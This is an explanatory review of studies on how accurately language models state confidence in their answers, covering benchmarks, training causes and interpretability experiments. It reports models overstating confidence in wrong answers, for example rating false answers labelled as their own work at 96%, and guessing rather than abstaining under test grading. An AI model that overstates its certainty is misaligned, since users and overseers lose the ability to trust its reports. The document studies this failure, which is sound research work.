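| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | None beyond the answer | Close to 1 once the trace has settled on an answer, right or wrong |
| Token probabilities along the trace | Token probabilities | Little beyond the answer | May reflect mainly the length of the trace |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short extra pass | The model approves errors that it finds plausible |
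| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | Changes with the wording of the request, and nothing ties it to actual frequencies |
| Sample agreement | Text only | One full trace per sample | High for errors that the model repeats on every run |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, or token probabilities for the weighted version | Several samples, plus a model to compare meanings | Zero for repeated errors; can separate answers that are compatible |
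| Probe | Activations | Checked answers in advance, then almost nothing | Loses accuracy on new kinds of question |
| Classifier that reads the trace | Text of the trace | Checked answers in advance, then one pass of a small model | Modest ranking on new datasets |

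## How accurate is the confidence that current models state?

Stated confidence had the worst calibration of the estimators in the RMCB comparison, but it is also the easiest to get.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured the accuracy of stated confidence in 11 models on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of analyses. Developers market five of the models as reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six are chat models such as GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1. All 11 date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger systems have since replaced them.

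On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The two levels depend on how one weights the question sets. Pooling every question, using the figures for each set in the paper's appendix, gives about 81% and 72%, but the gap is nine points either way. It also hides large differences between the sets, as these averages over the 11 models show:

| Question set | Questions | Stated (%) | Right (%) | Gap (points) |
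|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 173 | 82.0 | 94.4 | −12.4 |
| Science trivia | 995 | 91.0 | 96.2 | −5.2 |
| True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92.4 | 82.0 | +10.4 |
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a US law school entrance exam | 86 | 84.0 | 58.6 | +25.4 |
| Life expectancy (LifeEval) | 751 | 60.6 | 53.4 | +7.2 |
| Judging prepared answers (HaluEval) | 1,790 | 68.9 | 52.1 | +16.8 |

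The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. On the logic puzzles, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both had an average stated confidence of about 81%, but o3 solved 97% of the puzzles and Sonnet 3.7 solved 42%.

In HaluEval, unlike in the other sets, the model sees a question with a ready-made answer, which the prompt presents as the model's own earlier work, and gives the probability that the answer is correct. About half of the answers are deliberately false, so 52% are correct whichever model judges them. A model that could tell true from false would give high probabilities to the correct answers and low ones to the false answers, averaging about 52%. o3 averaged 54%, but Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, so it must have given high probabilities to most of the false answers too.

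### A test with known probabilities

The sets in the table differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the subject and format the same. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at which an American man who has reached 25 will die, then states how certain it is that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The person's sex, the age already reached and the margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) vary between questions.

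The correct confidence follows from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. They give q(i), the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, a guess g with a margin of r years is right with probability

Σ S(i) × q(i), summed from i = g − r to i = g + r,

where S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × … × (1 − q(i − 1)) is the chance of reaching age i. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that a third of people die in each year of age from 100 on. For a person of 100, a guess of 101 with a margin of one year covers deaths at 100, 101 and 102, so it is right with probability 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 = 0.70. A model that states 90% for that guess is 20 points too high, and one question is enough to show it. On ordinary questions, it takes many answers to find such an error.

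With the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. They lowered their confidence as the task got harder, but not nearly enough.

Differences in ability can't explain much of the variation in calibration between these models. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models had an accuracy within four percentage points of that. Yet their mean confidence ranged from 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.8% for Claude Haiku 3. The reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

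Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. They define difficulty as 1 minus the chance that the best possible guess is right, so if a model guesses well, its accuracy falls one point for each added point of difficulty. For such a model, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.732 for the chat models and 0.168 for the reasoning models.

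Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public and were probably in the training data. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 11 models in the study, check all the answers, including its own, for signs that the model knew specific values from the tables. It found strong signs in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. On the answers with no such signs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 and Sonnet 4 had 0.071, compared with an average of 0.133 for the chat models, so the advantage doesn't come entirely from memorized tables. But GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, had an ECE of 0.084 on such answers, only slightly higher than Sonnet 4's. The chat group also contains most of the older and smaller models, so the comparison doesn't isolate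 the effect of reasoning.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People become more overconfident as tasks get harder and are underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favor the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy.

Suppose half the questions on an exam are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. If it can't tell which are which, the best it can do is state 70% confidence on every question. It is then perfectly calibrated over the whole exam, but 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half. Both gaps shrink if the model can partly tell the halves apart, but they disappear only if it can do so completely. Dawid's forecaster who always says 50% has the same weakness.

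Random error has a similar effect because confidence can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right figure is 98%, a ten-point error downward gives 88%, but a ten-point error upward can only reach 100%. The average of the two is 94%, which is too low. Near the bottom of the scale, the same errors push the average up.

Noise explains the LifeEval results less well than those of the hypothetical exam, because each LifeEval question states its margin, so a model doesn't have to guess whether an exact year is harder to hit than a forty-year range. Noise also explains only the tilt, with too much confidence at one end and too little at the other. It doesn't explain why average confidence over all six sets is nine points too high. Michael and colleagues suspect that models also lack relevant knowledge and have no sign that it is missing.

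The study's average depends partly on its choice of questions, as any overall figure for overconfidence does. The same 11 models were underconfident on the science trivia and reading passages combined, but overconfident by 25 points on the logic puzzles.

### Newer models on private questions

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) reported results for 15 models, most of them more recent. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions are puzzles about physical objects, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another quarter are calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask about things nobody could know without having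 been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Each model answered every question three times and gave its chance of being right as a whole number from 0 to 100.

The table gives seven of the sixteen results. Its fourth column is the Brier score a model would have got if it had stated its own average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast | ECE |
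|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

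The leading models' stated confidence was informative about individual answers, since they scored far better than they would have by stating the same confidence every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than a constant confidence would have, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google released later, did much worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead compare the models with a random guesser that states 25% every time and scores 0.1875, and five of the models score worse than that. A random guesser scores well because its failures are so easy to predict, so this baseline is harsh for Claude Opus 4.1, which answered two thirds of the questions correctly and whose confidence was informative.

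Claude Opus 4.6 stated too little confidence in all four categories, although language models are usually described as overconfident. Part of this underconfidence comes from questions that were meant to be unanswerable. On those, the better models stated about 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they answered correctly far more often than that, possibly because the options contained clues.

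ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The evidence for that is thin, since Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score to three decimals and it varied by 0.006 to 0.012 between runs. By ECE, GPT-5 beats both. The comparison with people is weaker still, because it rests on one volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The paper's figures for that person don't quite add up either: the accuracies in the four equal categories average 66%, while the overall accuracy is given as 70.5%.

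### Confidence after a search through documents

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September audit by Sánchez (2026), tested six models on tasks closer to office work than multiple-choice questions are. Each model got a folder of invented financial documents and tools to search it. The 41 questions each needed two to five linked look-ups, such as finding which version of a fund's rules was in force on a given date and then what that version allowed. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with those documents buried among irrelevant ones, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

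These are the results for answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more:

| | Relevant documents only: answers | Stated (%) | Right (%) | Buried: answers | Stated (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9 | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 122 | 99.9 | 85.2 | 103 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 104 | 97.6 | 85.6 | 101 | 97.4 | 78.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 85 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
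| Claude Fable 5 | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 105 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 76 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol put all 123 of its answers in this top group and was 15.6 points overconfident. Someone who double-checked only answers with a confidence below 90 would have checked nothing and missed 21 wrong answers. The last three models in the table were close to calibrated in the top group and also gave lower confidences, though not always accurately. Qwen3.8-Max gave 13 answers a confidence in the eighties, and only 5 of them were right.

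The size of these gaps is uncertain because the grading program made mistakes. It looked for the expected text inside the answer, so it could mark "$8.4M" wrong when the key had "$8.4 million". A version that accepted such equivalents changed 46 of nearly 1,500 verdicts, all from wrong to right. If those changes were spread evenly over the models, each gap would shrink by about three points. Sánchez also found two questions that contradicted their own source documents. In the buried condition, the models had stated confidence of 80 or more on 72% of their wrong answers, and a broader provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%. The 15.6-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore probably too large, but only a lot of grading errors could explain all of it.

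### One model on several tasks

GPT-5.6 Sol has now appeared in enough studies to compare it with itself. The same audit included a quiz about reading charts, with 34 questions in three variants each. In another study, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 19 models 198 portraits, one at a time. A third of the portraits were photographs of real people and the rest were AI-generated versions of them. The models said which was which and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. (When the paper says that models haven't matched human "calibration", it means the balance between wrongly suspecting real photographs and wrongly trusting generated ones.)

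| Task | Stated (%) | Right (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting generated portraits | 92.9 | 92.8 | +0.1 |
| Reading charts | 97.9 | 97.1 | +0.8 |
| Searching documents | 98.5 | 82.9 | +15.6 |
| Open conjectures (Ultra version) | 61.7 | 10.3 | +51.4 |

The first row makes the model look slightly better calibrated than it was, because Kim and colleagues gave real photographs half the weight when they computed accuracy but not when they averaged confidence. With every portrait weighted equally, the model was right on 180 of 198, or 90.9%, which makes it two points overconfident. The result also comes from a prompt with one set of four example images. With one of the other sets they tried, accuracy fell to 84.5%. If the stated confidence had stayed at 93%, the gap would have been about 8 points.

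The table suggests, but can't establish by itself, that a model's calibration depends on the task, and that calling a model "well-calibrated" means little without naming the task. The rows differ in much more than the task. In the last row the model forecast its success before it began, while in the others it rated finished answers. The document search required tools, unlike the portraits. Khaitan and colleagues also had the model select conjectures to which it gave a confidence of at least 50%, so with 10.3% solved, the gap had to be at least about 40 points.

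Another result shows how much such details may matter. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) had models write proofs for 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science and state their confidence. A separate verifier accepted between 12% and 18% of GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs, depending on the model's effort setting. That success rate isn't far above the one on the conjectures, yet the model's calibration error was only 4 to 12 points, on a measure like ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them and so gives large ones more weight. Evidently, a model's confidence can be off by much less than 50 points on research mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 had errors of about 2 points on the same problems, but the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs, and a model with that success rate can get such a low error by stating very low confidence in every proof.

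The study by Michael and colleagues allows a better test because, within each question set, all 11 models answered the same questions with the same instructions. This gives 66 pairings of model and question set, each with a gap between stated confidence and accuracy. An analysis of variance, which divides the spread of these gaps according to its source, attributes 53% of it to the question sets and about a sixth to the models. The remaining 30% comes from particular pairings, such as Claude Sonnet 4 with the prepared answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 39 points overconfident on the logic puzzles and 14 points underconfident on the reading passages. Knowing which model stated a confidence therefore helps fairly little in judging how far off it is, unless one also knows the kind of question.

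Each model seems to state a similar level of confidence from task to task, while its accuracy varies with the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on both the charts and the documents. It was nearly calibrated on the charts because it happened to get about 97% of them right. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated about 98% on the charts but got 84% right, so it was overconfident by 13 points. o3 was underconfident on five of the six question sets and overconfident by only 2 points on the other.

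### A few favorite numbers

Part of that habit is a preference for multiples of 5. On LifeEval, they made up 91% of the figures from the chat models and 61% of those from the reasoning models. GPT-4o and three other chat models gave only multiples of 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 29% and 18%, were close to the 20% expected from a model with no preference.

Small models can state nearly the same confidence for every answer. Cacioli's preregistered study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When asked simply for a percentage, these models stated close to the maximum in more than 90% of their answers, right or wrong, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Cacioli treats this as a failure of validity, not calibration. A thermometer that always reads two degrees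 high is miscalibrated, but one stuck at 40 isn't measuring temperature. The models' activations do contain information about which answers are right. On the same questions, probes of those activations ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8, while stated confidence was near chance.

A model that states the same high confidence on every question is most overconfident on hard ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, and they got 16% to 29% right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the confidence implied by the token probabilities they computed for their answers.

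An older result shows that a model can seem well calibrated because the confidence it usually states happens to be close to its accuracy. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) reports that the largest Llama 2 chat model stated either 0.7 or 0.8 on 96% of a set of common-sense questions and on 97% of a general-knowledge exam. It got 71% of the common-sense questions right, which gave it a respectable ECE of 0.069. On the exam it got 53% right, and the ECE was 0.236. When the researchers had it choose a phrase and converted the phrase to a number, the number was 0.9 on 96% of the common-sense questions. The ECE on that set rose to 0.189, although the accuracy was almost the same.

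The confidence that newer models state also depends on the scale they are given. *Rescaling confidence* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested scales from 0–5 to 0–100, including unusual ones such as 0–73. The models' answers kept clustering on a few round numbers. A 0–20 scale consistently gave more informative answers than the usual 0–100, which suggests that models don't use the extra precision of a hundred steps.

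*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence agrees across different formats. It compared three formats, including a whole number from 0 to 100 and a choice of verbal labels, and required a correlation of at least 0.60 between them to call stated confidence a stable property of a model. It concluded that stated confidence is not a stable property.

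## Why do models overstate their confidence?

Developers train a language model in stages that reward different things. During pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers call the result a base model. Developers then usually train it to imitate good example answers, to produce answers that people prefer and, for reasoning models, to reach answers that a program can check. Overconfidence could enter at any stage, but the evidence points mostly to the later ones.

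### What prediction training rewards

Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving each token the probability with which it really comes next. Suppose a certain name follows a certain kind of sentence 60% of the time, and the model gives it 70%. Its average loss is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696.

At 60% the loss would be 0.673. Training keeps adjusting the model toward lower loss, so its token probabilities should end up roughly calibrated.

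OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The base model was well calibrated, and the later version was clearly worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plot. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same kind of decline in Anthropic's models in 2022.

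In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer is a single token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied when calibration extends to free-text answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, a form of sample agreement. Suppose the most common answer is right only 60% of the time on questions with 70% agreement. The model could then lower its loss by making that answer a little less likely on all such questions. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that agreement is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower the loss.

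The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture. They assume that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn, and that this one is easy only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. To test this, they trained small add-ons to base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from a math question alone. The models that learned this more easily were also better calibrated.

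In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Models with further training were often overconfident. The explanation doesn't cover models that reason first, because they usually can't predict their answer before reasoning. Base models that reasoned through math problems were underconfident.

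None of this makes a model's stated confidence accurate. A base model is trained to continue "I'm this sure:" by predicting the number the writer would have put there. That number depends on how people write about their confidence, and only indirectly on how often the model is right.

### Rewards favor the best guess

Imitating example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, but training by reward does not. Suppose a model's information supports answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If it gives A in a share a of its runs and earns one point for a right answer, its average reward is

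0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a.

This is highest at a = 1, so the model should answer A every time. Its sample agreement is then 100%, while its accuracy is 60%. Under the logarithmic score, the best choice would be a = 0.6. Always giving the best guess is sensible, but it removes the variation between runs that would have shown the model's uncertainty.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and that second version after further training on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. The argument predicts this result, but the evidence comes from a single family of models from 2023, and the last stage changed the training data as well as the loss.

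Preference training could also inflate stated confidence if people comparing two answers tend to choose the one that sounds surer. Training would then reward the model for sounding sure, whether or not it is right. The three-model comparison doesn't test this because it measured agreement, not stated confidence.

### Paying only for right answers

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers and nothing else. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on math problems, with its long reasoning mode turned off, and tested it on a 2024 competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its expected calibration error, counting only the confidence bands where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though its accuracy improved.

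This is direct evidence that overconfidence can grow during training that rewards only correctness, but it comes from one model and one small test. Where Ma and colleagues report these figures, they also don't say whether the model stated its confidence as a number or they computed it from token probabilities.

Ma and colleagues' proof that overconfidence is built into the method claims too much. It concludes that the best possible model puts all its probability on a single correct reasoning trace, but if two traces both reach the right answer, splitting the probability between them earns the same reward. It does follow that the best possible model always answers the training questions correctly, so complete confidence on those questions would be justified. But Ma and colleagues argue that a model trained to such extremes also stays nearly certain on new questions that closely resemble the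 training ones, although a small change in a question can make the old answer wrong.

When training rewards only correctness, "12, and I'm 95% sure" gets the same reward as "12, and I'm 40% sure". This reward doesn't push the model to exaggerate its stated confidence, but it also doesn't correct a figure that is too high.

### The grading argument

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace confident false answers to two causes. The first is pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know only the ones it has read. For facts of this kind they prove that, with high probability,

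error rate ≥ s − δ − (terms that are small for large training sets and many possible wrong answers),

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out a related limit in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, which defines a fact as any statement in the source of the training text. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

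This first cause explains wrong answers but not overconfidence. A base model that gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365 will almost always get a person's birthday wrong, yet its probabilities are calibrated.

The second cause is how tests are graded. Most give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so a guess is never worse and usually better. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The instructions for the tenth suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

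A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the penalty therefore has to be

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) The expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80% confident and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points for one that is 70% confident, so the second model should abstain.

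Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, show how much the choice of penalty can matter. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. The last three columns apply different penalties to their results:

| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
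|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

Although o4-mini got three quarters of the questions wrong, it had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. Its lead came from guessing. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

### What grading leaves unexplained

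The argument shows that developers who choose models by accuracy have a reason to prefer ones that guess, but not how much of today's overconfidence comes from that preference. The obvious test would be to train the same model under two grading schemes and compare the results, which Kalai and colleagues didn't do. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate*, its article about the preprint, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

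Guessing is also different from overstating confidence. A student who guesses on an exam loses nothing by admitting afterward that it was a guess, and neither does a model that answers and then states 20% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make this distinction, noting that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Their argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it would guess and then state 95% confidence.

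A shared incentive also does not easily explain differences between models. Nearly all developers report results on the same kinds of tests, yet Claude Opus 4.6 and o3 were mostly underconfident in the tests described earlier. The hard-easy effect would produce some overconfidence on hard questions even without a bad incentive.

Telling models that a test rewards abstaining makes them guess less, but still far too often, which suggests that the test's rules aren't the only reason they guess. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by offering part of a point for abstaining. This makes the same choices optimal as a penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers converted the scores to the penalty scale, on which abstaining scores zero. When abstaining was worth half a point, equivalent to a penalty of 1, all four models scored better than when they didn't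 know the scoring rule; GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. But when abstaining was worth 0.75 or 0.9 points, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Either training has made guessing a habit that instructions only partly override, or the models misjudge how likely they are to be right.

### A missing signal or an unreported one

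A model that states 95% confidence in a wrong answer may have had no usable sign that the answer was wrong, or it may have had one that its stated confidence didn't reflect. Better reporting would fix only the second failure. Even a model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong could avoid being overconfident on average by stating its average accuracy every time. A model that is overconfident on average must therefore misjudge, or fail to report, its overall success rate.

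Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked for a hidden signal in the activations at the point where a model writes its confidence. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into next-token probabilities. In the original model, most of the probability ended up on high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong. After the model was trained with a reward for accurate confidence, the probability ended up on low numbers for many wrong answers and on more moderate numbers for right ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that the signal was already in the model and that training improved its translation into a number. They support this with the finding that training left the structure of the activations largely intact.

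Before training, the model's confidence was high for right and wrong answers alike, which would happen whether it had no signal of correctness or had one it didn't report. The improvement after training is more informative, but most of it required no information about individual answers. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, with accuracy at about 36%. A model that stated 36% confidence every time would have scored 0.230, achieving about four fifths of that improvement. The remaining fifth did require information about individual answers, though training could have created some of it.

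Probes of an unchanged model avoid this last problem. In the small open-weight models described earlier, probes could partly separate right answers from wrong ones while stated confidence was close to chance, so those models contained information that their stated confidence didn't reflect. But on the unfamiliar questions of the RMCB benchmark, even the best estimator based on activations ranked answers only weakly. The models may lack much of the information needed to tell whether an answer is right, or the estimator may have missed it by using the wrong part of the model.

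### How a model computes the number it states

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) changed the activations and measured the effect on the model's stated confidence. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, where all six researchers work. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break and a request to rate its confidence, in that order. The researchers wanted to know whether the model evaluates its answer before it reaches the request or only then.

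Researchers first found the direction in the model's activations that separates high from low confidence. Pushing the activations in that direction at the line break changed the rating the model gave later, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The same push worked best in layers 30 to 35 at the last token before the rating, and had no effect at the token just after the line break. Because this kind of language model reads from left to right, its activations at the line break can't depend on a later request for a rating, so the model had apparently already evaluated its answer by then.

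Two other experiments support this. When Kumaran and colleagues copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. In the other experiment, blocking the last token from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking it from drawing directly on the line break changed about 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, possibly because the information traveled through the tokens in between.

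The stored evaluation contains more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Yet one of those measures, the average log-probability, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Token probabilities were thus at least as good a guide to correctness as stated confidence, which reflected little of them. This is fairly good evidence that the model has information about whether its answers are correct that it doesn't report, at least for short trivia answers.

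Kumaran and colleagues could also read correctness and confidence from the activations at places where changing them had no effect on the model's confidence rating. A successful probe may therefore pick up information that does not affect that rating.

These experiments explain where the confidence rating comes from better than why it is too high. A model could evaluate each answer automatically, store the result and report it accurately, and still be overconfident because the evaluation was too favorable. Gemma was also fairly well calibrated on these questions, with an ECE of 0.12, and in the main experiments it gave its rating without writing any reasoning. Most results were similar in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, but disrupting the line break alone had no clear effect because the reasoning trace also carried information about confidence.

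Outsiders can't run such experiments on closed models, but they can compare a model's answers to the same question. In their tests of the four frontier models, Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This raised every model's score when the models were told that abstaining would earn credit, so disagreement between runs provided information that the models weren't using when they decided whether to answer. They weren't necessarily withholding that information, because a single run has no access to another run's answer.

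## Does longer reasoning make confidence more reliable?

Even a single run can include several candidate answers if its trace is long enough. Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, report that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable chat models in 33 of 36 comparisons. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, conclude that reasoning models become even more overconfident when they reason for longer. Much of the conflict arises because the first study compared reasoning models with chat models, while the second examined how reasoning models change as they reason for longer. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

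### Two models, or one model with more time

Yoon and colleagues paired six open-weight reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with chat models from the same families. The models answered six sets of 1,000 questions and rated their confidence in each answer by choosing one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). A reasoning model counted as better only if it had a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC than the chat model it was paired with.

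The count of 33 should be 32, because the paper's tables contain four exceptions among the 36 comparisons. In one of them, a reasoning model had an ECE of 0.105 on a mathematics set where its partner had 0.094. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical results to three decimals on all six sets, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Leaving one of them out gives 26 of 30 comparisons, which is still a large majority.

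Better calibration could follow from better answers, because an overconfident model that gets more questions right without changing its confidence has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. To limit this effect, Yoon and colleagues included two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, on which reasoning changes accuracy relatively little. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and the chat model paired with it got 64%, yet the reasoning model had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). If both models were overconfident in every confidence band, their average confidence was about 78% and 89%, so the reasoning model's confidence was about 11 points lower while its accuracy was only 7 points lower.

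This advantage depends partly on how the models express their confidence. When they wrote a probability instead of choosing a phrase, the reasoning models still had the higher AUROC in all eight pairings that Yoon and colleagues tested, but their ECE on NonambigQA was worse in three of four pairings. Mei and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, so some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the response format.

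Separately trained models, like the reasoning and chat models in the LifeEval comparison, differ in more than trace length. Qwen3 allows a cleaner test because the same parameters can run with or without extended reasoning. In a separate run, where the confidence phrases had no numbers attached, turning on extended reasoning lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

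That shows that extended reasoning helps, but not that adding more keeps helping. When Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of a finished trace, calibration did not reliably improve.

### All questions, or only the failed ones

Mei and colleagues tested two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The questions covered school science (ARC-Challenge), five subjects from a general-knowledge exam (MMLU), graduate-level science (GPQA), problems that need unstated intermediate steps (StrategyQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). More effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average across the models and question sets, a result they leave out of their abstract.

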